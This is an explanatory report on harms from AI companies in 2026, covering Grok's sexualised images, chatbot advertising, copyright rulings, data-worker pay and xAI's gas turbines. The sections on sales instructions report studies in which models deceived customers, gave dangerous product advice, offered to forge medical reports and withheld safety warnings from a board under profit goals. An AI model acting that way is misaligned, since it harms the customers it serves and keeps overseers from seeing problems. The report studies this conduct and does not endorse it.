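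X gained attention, at least for a while. On 6 January its head of product announced that four days of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. The scandal was already public. Three days earlier, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) had quoted a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot runs that account, so the post is a weak admission, but it makes it hard to believe that managers hadn't heard about the problem. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Their suspicion is unproven, and neglect would also explain much of what happened. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

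### Erotica in ChatGPT

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he said OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Erotica isn't the same as an avatar, but in the interview he had been unusually direct in admitting that OpenAI expected sexual content to help it grow.

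OpenAI delayed its erotic ChatGPT feature twice and shelved it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company told the Financial Times that it would wait for long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date as of September.

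OpenAI's own advisers on wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan for an "Adult Mode". The company's age-estimation software also mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million children.

Engineers can make such a check stricter, but it will then mistake more adults for children. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million underage users and 700 million adult ones, and a stricter setting lets through only 2% of the minors but mistakes 10% of the adults for children. Then 2 million minors still get in, and 70 million adults have to show a document or scan their face. Many would reasonably hesitate to hand over a passport to read erotica, since the company or its contractor could leak the record.

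### What made each company change

| Decision | Warning | Expected gain | Who bore the harm | What changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI opened companions to teenagers | Users' close attachment | Users and investment | Teenagers and their families | Lawsuits and regulators, after a year |
| Meta allowed romantic talk with children | Safety staff's objections | A place in a new market | Children | A reporter's questions |
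| xAI let Grok undress people | Similar images in August 2025 | Traffic and subscriptions | People in photographs | Public outcry, in steps over two weeks |
| OpenAI planned erotica | Advisers' opposition and a faulty age check | Growth | Nobody, since it never launched | Advisers, staff and investors |

All four companies had some warning, so ignorance doesn't explain why they acted differently. OpenAI changed course before anyone was hurt, and the people who objected to its plans included some whose money and work it needed. xAI didn't need anything from the women in Grok's pictures. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping, but because investors were worried, stopping may also have been the better commercial decision.

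### How far adult choice goes

There are good reasons to allow erotica. It is legal for adults in most democracies, a story about invented people has no real victim, and a ban by careful companies may send customers to less careful competitors. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and a company with hundreds of millions of users should be slow to impose its taste on them.

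This argument depends on consent, so it can't justify romantic conversation with a child, who can't give it. Nor can it justify letting a user undress a real person in a picture without that person's consent. Musk could consent only to bikini pictures of himself.

Adults who use companion chatbots are a harder case because they consent, though sometimes on false information. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) notes that the teenage version of ChatGPT is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan takes this as proof that OpenAI knowingly leaves harmful features on for adults. That goes too far, because limits that suit a 13-year-old would also obstruct a novelist or a nurse. But his example is a good one, because adults can enjoy a romance they know is fiction, and a company doesn't respect that choice if it lets its chatbot convince them the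 romance is real.

### The European ban and other responses

Several countries blocked Grok in January, and regulators in countries including Britain and Brazil opened inquiries. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This helps only after someone has made and shared the image.

On 2 December 2026 the European Union went further and banned the tools. Under the AI Act, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. General-purpose systems can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).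 The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At SpaceX's recent rate of revenue, 7% would be about $4 billion.

The wording may exclude much of what Grok produced. Many of its pictures showed people in bikinis, which cover the intimate parts, so regulators would have to read the clause broadly to include them. The European Commission's guidelines on such questions are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

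Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban. The Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess risks, yet X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December, eleven months after the scandal. She is right that the older law could have been enough for images on X, but it does much less about images that people make privately in an app, which the new ban covers.

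The immediate problem is enforcing the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million from the EU, though one person may account for many visits.

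A small nudification site run from outside Europe can ignore a fine, but it still needs customers to find it. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has therefore asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. Those companies have offices in Europe and a lot of revenue to lose there.

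## Advertising and sales instructions inside chatbots

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing or take the cheapest subscription, and since February 2026 OpenAI has also earned money by showing them advertisements. An advertiser wants a sale, while the user may be better off buying something else or nothing at all. Chatbots can create this conflict of interest in three ways:

- A company shows a labelled advertisement beside an answer, without letting the advertiser affect the answer.
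- A company takes payment to change the answer itself, for instance so that the chatbot recommends a sponsor's hotel.
- A business that puts a chatbot on its own website instructs it to sell the business's products.

Labelled advertisements are the mildest of these practices, because users can see and ignore them. Paid recommendations are much harder to spot, since people often ask for advice on matters they can't judge themselves. Shops have long given their staff sales instructions, but customers know that a shop assistant works for the shop. They may expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they can't see the instructions in its system prompt.

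### How ChatGPT's advertisements work

In January, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it planned to show ads below some answers to adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. It promised to label the ads, to keep them from influencing answers, and never to sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It also said it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18.

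ChatGPT matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes this as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

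Suppose someone is planning a trip. A hotel chain with a relevance score of 0.4 bids $5 a click, and a guesthouse with a score of 0.8 bids $3. The guesthouse wins because its bid times its relevance is 2.4, compared with 2.0 for the chain, and it pays $2.50 a click. But the chain would win if it bid more than $6, so a rich advertiser can still outbid a more relevant one.

The search-marketing firm SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT showed ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. That was about 2.5% of the company's revenue, or roughly $1 a year per weekly user, compared with $96 a year for a Go subscription.

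Advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use a better chatbot more often. But ad revenue of $1 a user covers little of OpenAI's losses. 杨 (2026) notes in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* that the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public and has to justify a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to show more ads or earn more from each one.

### What changed after the launch

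At first only large companies could advertise in ChatGPT, because OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views and required a commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. In May it let American businesses buy ads themselves and pay only when someone clicked (OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By late August most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. These payment terms make an answer that leads to a purchase more valuable to OpenAI than one that persuades the user not to buy. They give OpenAI more incentive to change ChatGPT's answers, though they don't show that it has done so.

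Several of the original limits have loosened:

| At launch | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ads only for people who had logged in | By May, American advertisers could also reach people who hadn't |
| A promise of guardrails against narrow targeting | In August, targeting by location and "custom audiences" |
| Ads at the bottom of answers | In October, plans for picture ads while ChatGPT generates an image |
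| Advertisers saw total views and clicks | By May, they could also measure purchases and sign-ups |

Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported the change for people who hadn't logged in. OpenAI announced the new targeting in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and the picture ads in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system by 21 October and that it covered 89 countries.

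None of this clearly breaks a promise, since OpenAI had said it was running a test and would add new formats. Custom audiences are the hardest change to reconcile with its earlier assurances, because on other platforms they let an advertiser aim ads at a list of particular people, such as past customers. Showing ads to people without an account also weakens the protection for children, because OpenAI has less information to guess a user's age from.

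OpenAI's privacy promise covers only what it gives to advertisers. Advertisers now send OpenAI data about what people buy after seeing an ad, so OpenAI can learn more about its users without any advertiser reading a chat. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time spent and still try to get people to visit more often, as it did with its 2025 target of 5% more daily users, and every visit is another chance to show an ad.

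OpenAI also said in January that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It still screens conversations, but sensitive topics are hard to separate from ordinary ones. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists WeightWatchers among the successful advertisers. Its ads may have appeared beside recipes rather than medical questions, but they might still harm someone with an eating disorder.

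### Hitzig's objections and Anthropic's promise

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in the New York Times. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't think advertising was wrong in itself.

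Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that would give it an incentive to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies but later abandoned both promises. Ten months of evidence partly supports her, since OpenAI has quickly loosened practical limits on ads, but nobody has shown that it broke its central promise to keep ads out of answers.

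She also argued that there are options besides advertising and a chatbot for the rich. She suggested that businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free users, or that an independent body could have binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations. OpenAI's principles don't provide for such a body, so the company itself judges whether it keeps them.

Anthropic promised in February that Claude would carry no sponsored links and that advertisers would not influence its answers or place products in them. It gave the example of a user who can't sleep. A chatbot without advertisers can look for the cause, but advertising would also give the company a reason to have the chatbot sell the user something. The commitment is clear and outsiders can partly check it, although Anthropic reserved the right to change it if it explained why.

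The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. It was also good marketing. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials showed chatbots interrupting personal advice to pitch a product. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out that kind of advertising. He was right about OpenAI's stated policy, but the commercials showed the danger that worried Hitzig.

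Google sells ads in its AI search products. Meta uses its AI for product discovery and ad targeting, but *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no official statement in May about whether advertisers could pay for a place in its chatbot's answers. Without one, Meta's users have less to hold the company to than OpenAI's users do.

### When payment changes the answer

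*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly tilted an answer towards a product. Outsiders could partly check this by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads, but they would miss a tilt that affected both. OpenAI said in March that advertising had not reduced its measures of users' trust, but users don't lose trust over a tilt they haven't noticed, so those measures can't show whether answers are tilted.

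Research suggests that many users wouldn't notice ads in a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers and found that this lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Ordinary quality checks could easily miss a drop that small. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin, write in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) that many participants later said the chatbot had influenced their decisions.

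Models also tend to follow a company's instructions to favour a sponsor. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which describes that experiment, reports that a user's short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in tests on twelve models. This helps only users who think to ask, and those who don't suspect a sponsor have little reason to.

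Labelling an ad may not stop it from influencing a chatbot's answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI has said that people may soon be able to ask ChatGPT questions about an ad they see. If the model reads the ad to reply, OpenAI will have to show that the ad doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

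### Chatbots with orders to sell

Anthropic's promise covers its own chatbot but not every business that builds on its models. A shop can use a system prompt to instruct Claude, or any rival model, to sell. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models respond to such instructions in 32 scenarios covering healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each scenario, the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer.

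Petrova and Burden ran every scenario at five levels of commercial pressure. At the lowest level the model was a neutral assistant, and at the highest the prompt made revenue the only measure of success and told the model to leave out warnings that might put a buyer off. One AI model played the customer, and another scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it complied fully with harmful instructions). The researchers called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure, meaning that the model had actively harmed or deceived the customer.

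| Model | Catastrophic failures at the highest pressure | In healthcare alone | Correlation between danger and harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | -0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 17% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% | 0.06 |
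| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% | 0.29 |

None of the models was clearly more careful when the danger was greater, which would appear as a negative figure in the last column. Five models did significantly worse in the more dangerous scenarios, and the figures for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini are too close to zero to mean much. However, the researchers compared different scenarios rather than raising the stakes within one, so many of the dangerous scenarios may have been harder in other ways.

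Some of the failures could have endangered customers. Grok told a customer taking blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini recommended a cleaning product and told the customer to use it undiluted in a closed room, although its recorded reasoning had stated that the ingredients would produce toxic gas.

Claude Opus 4.5, which scored best, was also the judge. Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios, and all three judges rated Claude models higher by similar margins. People also scored 100 conversations, and their scores correlated strongly with Opus 4.5's, at 0.84. These checks make favouritism an unlikely explanation for Claude's result. They provide weaker support for the exact percentages, because a judge that always scored one point too high would correlate just as well with the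 human scores but put more conversations over the threshold of 7. Neither check tested the effect of using another Claude model to play the customer.

One published failure happened without any sales pressure. Mistral Large had a neutral prompt that told it to put the customer's safety first, but it still helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria behind her parents' backs, and offered to set up a fake exchange programme and send false medical reports. The low average scores with neutral prompts suggest that such cases were rare, but some of the failures under stronger sales pressure would probably have happened anyway. The paper doesn't report how many conversations each percentage is based on, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

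### Ordinary business language

Few companies would tell a chatbot to hide warnings, but many might tell it to maximise profit. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested that milder instruction on eight models acting as assistants to a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one of three internal documents, in which a manager gave reassurance about a worrying sign. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the total was still below the company's threshold for telling the board.

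Each model read each document 50 times under three sets of instructions, for a total of 3,600 trials. The first set had no profit goal. The second made profitability the main objective but warned equally against raising trivial matters and missing serious ones. The third also described the consequences of both mistakes. Under the second set, the share of answers that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

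The effect varied by model. OpenAI's o4-mini shifted by about 21 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly moved. In a follow-up on four models, goals such as growth and efficiency had effects similar to that of profit, but a safety goal had almost none. In So's view, this proves an alignment failure rather than obedience, since an obedient model should have become more cautious when told to prioritise safety. That doesn't quite follow, because the models may already have been treating safety as a goal. The documents were also deliberately ambiguous, so accepting a reassurance wasn't always a mistake.

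The practical result is still worrying, because a board can't act on a warning it never receives. The document most relevant to customers was about a bathroom cleaner that was a borderline case for a stronger eye-irritation warning. The profit instruction made little difference there, because models nearly always accepted the manager's lenient reading even without it.

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether models favour the executive they report to. Eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut research or marketing, and were told that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. In some trials the company was just short of the target, so a cut could secure the bonus. The prompt told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always told it to be objective.

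When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. The 3.8-point difference is the best measure of loyalty, because any adviser might react to a missed target. This evidence is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6.5% of the time. A follow-up gives better evidence, because models that reported to the chief executive responded much more strongly when the bonus was the chief executive's than when it was a colleague's.

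Five of the eight models cut significantly more when the chief executive's bonus was at stake, but the researchers had picked some of the eight because they expected them to respond. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and that it should ignore it removed about 80% of the effect in the four models tested. A general request to consider all stakeholders barely reduced the effect.

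### From simulations to real customers

These experiments are good evidence of the instructions' effect, because the researchers changed only the instructions. They can't show how often customers are harmed, which depends on how many businesses give such instructions, what they sell and whether customers follow the advice. If 1% of sales conversations took place under extreme instructions and 30% of those failed, the overall rate would be 0.3%, but nobody has published the actual share of conversations that take place under such instructions.

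A simulation also leaves out the lawsuits and bad reviews that restrain real businesses, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Although the milder profit instruction has a smaller effect than the extreme one, it may matter more in practice because far more companies are likely to use it.

The makers have since replaced many of the tested models, and some were already old when tested. The main trials by So and Imas, run in April 2026, used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's products. Newer models may resist better, since in a small preliminary test by So, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it spent more effort on reasoning. But the drug-advertisement result Shryock reported in November is a reason not to assume they do.

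### Who is responsible

A business should answer for what its chatbot tells customers, because the business chooses the products, writes the instructions and keeps the profit. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a passenger about refunds for a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

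The model's maker has a different duty, because it decides in training what the model will refuse and can test the model before selling it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, lets businesses restrict and direct the model but not turn it against users' basic interests. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that makers can largely prevent the worst failures, which makes it harder for Google or xAI to argue that prevention wasn't technically possible.

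Responsibility should depend on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. In the Syria case, the fault is mostly the maker's, because the business had asked for safety and the model did not follow that instruction. A business that orders a model to hide warnings is mainly to blame, though the maker shares the blame if its model follows the order. Blame is harder to assign for an ordinary profit instruction, because a manager who writes "maximize profitability" has no reason to expect fewer safety reports. The maker can measure that effect across thousands of trials and warn its customers, who could then add the kind of specific instruction that worked for So and Imas.

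Petrova and Burden also want transparency rules to cover the goals that businesses give their chatbots. A shop could display a notice that its assistant has instructions to promote the most profitable products at almost no cost. But the notice might reduce sales, so probably few shops would display one voluntarily.

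## Costs to authors, data workers and people living near data centres

Companies need written material, human labour and electricity to make a chatbot. They have sometimes obtained these cheaply or quickly by leaving people who aren't their customers to bear some of the losses and harm. Authors, data workers and people living near data centres depend mainly on courts, regulators and the companies' goodwill for any redress.

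### Books used for training

To train a model on a book, engineers need a digital copy. Software cleans the text and divides it into short pieces called tokens. The model then predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers after every prediction. This process makes several copies of the book. The finished model mostly stores patterns rather than whole books, though it can sometimes reproduce long passages.

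American law allows people to copy a work without permission if the use is fair. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that training is fair because a model uses books to learn how language works and then writes something new, much as a novelist learns by reading. They also argue that they couldn't negotiate with millions of copyright owners. This second argument is weaker now that OpenAI and others have signed licences with large publishers.

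In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, within days of each other, on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup held that this wasn't fair use, even if the company later trained on some of them. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

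In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their sales. Meta had discussed paying for licences before it turned to pirate libraries, and staff had escalated that decision to Zuckerberg. Chhabria thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

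The judges disagreed most about which harm counts. A romance writer could lose sales to thousands of machine-written romances, even if none of them copies a sentence of hers. Alsup saw this as ordinary competition, like that from children who learn to write at school. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce a limitless number of books. His argument seems stronger, but an author still has to show that the lost sales are real. Neither ruling binds other courts.

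Other courts have reached different results. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had copied a rival's legal summaries to build a search tool that did not use generative AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and a judge allowed its main claims to go ahead in April 2025. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised.

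Anthropic settled before a jury could decide what it owed for pirated copies of books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the copying is deliberate, so the total for the roughly 482,000 books in the case could have been between $360 million and $72 billion. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. Authors generally share this payment with their publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, when copyright owners had claimed about 91% of the books. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* reported that she rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large.

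Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files but can keep its models (Twin Cities News Talk's *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement* (2026)). The money compensates authors for piracy, not for training, so the settlement gives companies a strong reason to buy books but little reason to pay their authors. Alsup's ruling allows a company to buy a second-hand copy of a novel for $10, scan it and train on it without paying the novelist.

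Anthropic's use of pirated books harmed authors, but it didn't clearly breach a commitment, because the company hadn't promised to avoid them. It is still hard to reconcile with the company's stated purpose of responsible development.

### The people who label the data

Data workers show a model what good and harmful answers look like. They write sample answers, choose the better of two, describe pictures, and mark passages as violent or sexual so that a filter can learn to recognise similar ones. A system that writes autopsy reports, for instance, depends on people who sort and annotate thousands of examples (AFP, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025).

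In the best-known case, OpenAI needed labelled text to build a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing abusive material. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large operation in Nairobi, to label tens of thousands of passages. Some described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children in detail. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. One worker told TIME that he had suffered recurring visions after reading such a passage. Sama answered that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, that its fee also covered other costs, and that it offered counselling.

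Sama paid its workers in Nairobi about $2 an hour to read accounts of child abuse for OpenAI. The pay was not unusual for Nairobi, where the minimum for a receptionist was about $1.52 an hour, but the work was far more distressing than a receptionist's. OpenAI could easily have paid more. Its contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, which covers 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour, so another $2 an hour for the workers would have cost $32,000. OpenAI had agreed a price for the service and left wages to Sama, so nobody at OpenAI had to decide whether $2 was enough.

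Many companies hire data workers through contractors, which makes responsibility hard to assign. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes Sama as the middleman that supplied most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who rated answers from Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for how they treated their staff. This is generally correct under employment law, but Google can choose its suppliers and set minimum standards in their contracts.

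More recent accounts suggest that conditions have changed little. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) found that Kenyans still do underpaid work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and that some have organised as the Data Labelers Association. According to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, more than 100 former outsourcing workers in Kenya are seeking redress for what they call exploitative conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes American workers who also faced poor conditions, including unpaid training, long waits for tasks and no mental-health protection. The median worker in its survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. The survey probably over-represents people with a grievance, so it is better evidence that these problems occur than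 of how common they are.

The evidence on psychological harm is strongest for social-media moderators, whose work is similar to that of AI data workers. In a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. These moderators had chosen to sue and he had no comparison group, so the share among all moderators may be much lower, but the number is still too large to dismiss. Facebook paid American moderators $52 million in a 2020 settlement. The Kenyans who labelled text for ChatGPT are not known to have received similar compensation, and their treatment has been reported but not established in court.

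### xAI's turbines around Memphis

A large data centre can wait years to connect to the electricity grid. xAI avoided the wait by bringing in gas turbines on trailers. At its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, it ran 35 turbines without air permits, with estimated emissions of 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk's Memphis AI hub operates gas turbines without air permits*). Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

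Researchers disagree about how much the first site affected the air. At TIME's request, a University of Tennessee team analysed satellite data and found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3%, and peak levels next to the site by 79%. Other researchers found little change, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, though the nearest neighbourhoods had no permanent monitors. A University of Memphis professor's model also showed no threat to local air, but The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true* notes that this result holds only if xAI's own figures are accurate.

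The evidence is much stronger for the second site, which powers Colossus 2 from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by the civil-rights organisation that sued xAI, describes how the site began. On 25 July 2025, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans. Four days later, the regulator replied in two paragraphs that the turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers and each would stay less than a year. The site had 18 turbines by the end of August and 27 by December.

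In March 2026 xAI got a permit for 41 permanent turbines, all with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. But construction ran late, and the company kept adding temporary turbines. In July, Stanciuc (2026) used regulators' e-mails to reveal the number in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. By the end of the month there were 69, and only 14 had SCR.

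*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of xAI's turbines with levels over similar land 10 to 20 km away, on the same days and hours in different years. From April to July 2026, the local excess grew by an amount equal to about half the earlier average, the most unusual increase at any of 656 US urban locations. The excess grew as xAI added turbines and extended downwind, and two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain it. Of the roughly 116,000 people living in the hotspot, two-thirds are in Tennessee, three-quarters are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line.

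Estimates of the total emissions differ by a factor of four:

| Source of the figure | Nitrogen oxides, kg per hour | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permit for the permanent plant | 47 | Legal limits for 41 turbines with SCR |
| Qiang and colleagues | 216 | List of turbines, typical emissions and hours of use, April–July 2026 |
| Gauld and colleagues | 870 | Satellite images of the plume, after February 2026 |

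Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, checked their method at seven power plants that measure their own emissions. Its results were too low, so they multiplied the Southaven figure by 1.78. Without that correction, the figure would still be 489 kg an hour. However, gas deliveries to the site from mid-July to September imply 181 to 309 kg an hour, which supports Qiang and colleagues' lower estimate. Even that estimate is almost five times what the permit for the permanent plant allows.

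Using the lower emissions figure, Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, with damage worth $49 million. These deaths are a statistical estimate, so the people can't be identified. Using a newer study of how particles affect health would raise the estimate to about 8.5 deaths. If Gauld and colleagues are right about emissions, it would rise from 4.4 to roughly 18. The calculation leaves out asthma, ozone and the particles that turbines emit directly. More than 80% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines.

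The rules made this harm easy to ignore. Installing SCR costs the same however long a turbine stays at a site, but the damage it prevents adds up each year. Qiang and colleagues found that SCR on a new turbine prevents $1.49 to $1.62 of harm for each dollar spent over 30 years. It isn't worth the cost over a temporary stay, or if Mississippi counts only the damage to its own residents. They propose that emission standards should follow a turbine from site to site, which would solve the problem of temporary stays and much of the problem of uncounted damage in other states.

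Permits would reduce the harm but not end it. A report publicised by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) estimated the health damage from xAI's 41 permanent turbines at $30 million to $44 million a year. Other companies also burn gas on site. By mid-2026, American developers were working on 189 gigawatts of gas power for data centres, nearly double the amount six months earlier.

Neighbours also complain of noise. For *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney visited a family whose children can't sleep through the droning, despite a $7 million sound wall. Their mortgage is about $500 a month, and the mother doesn't think they could afford to move. Residents have filed a separate class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

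### The lawsuit and what residents could get

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten national security, and the Pentagon's AI chief testified that Grok was one of only four suitable frontier models. These are reasons to keep Colossus 2 running, but they don't explain why most of the turbines lacked SCR when 14 had it.

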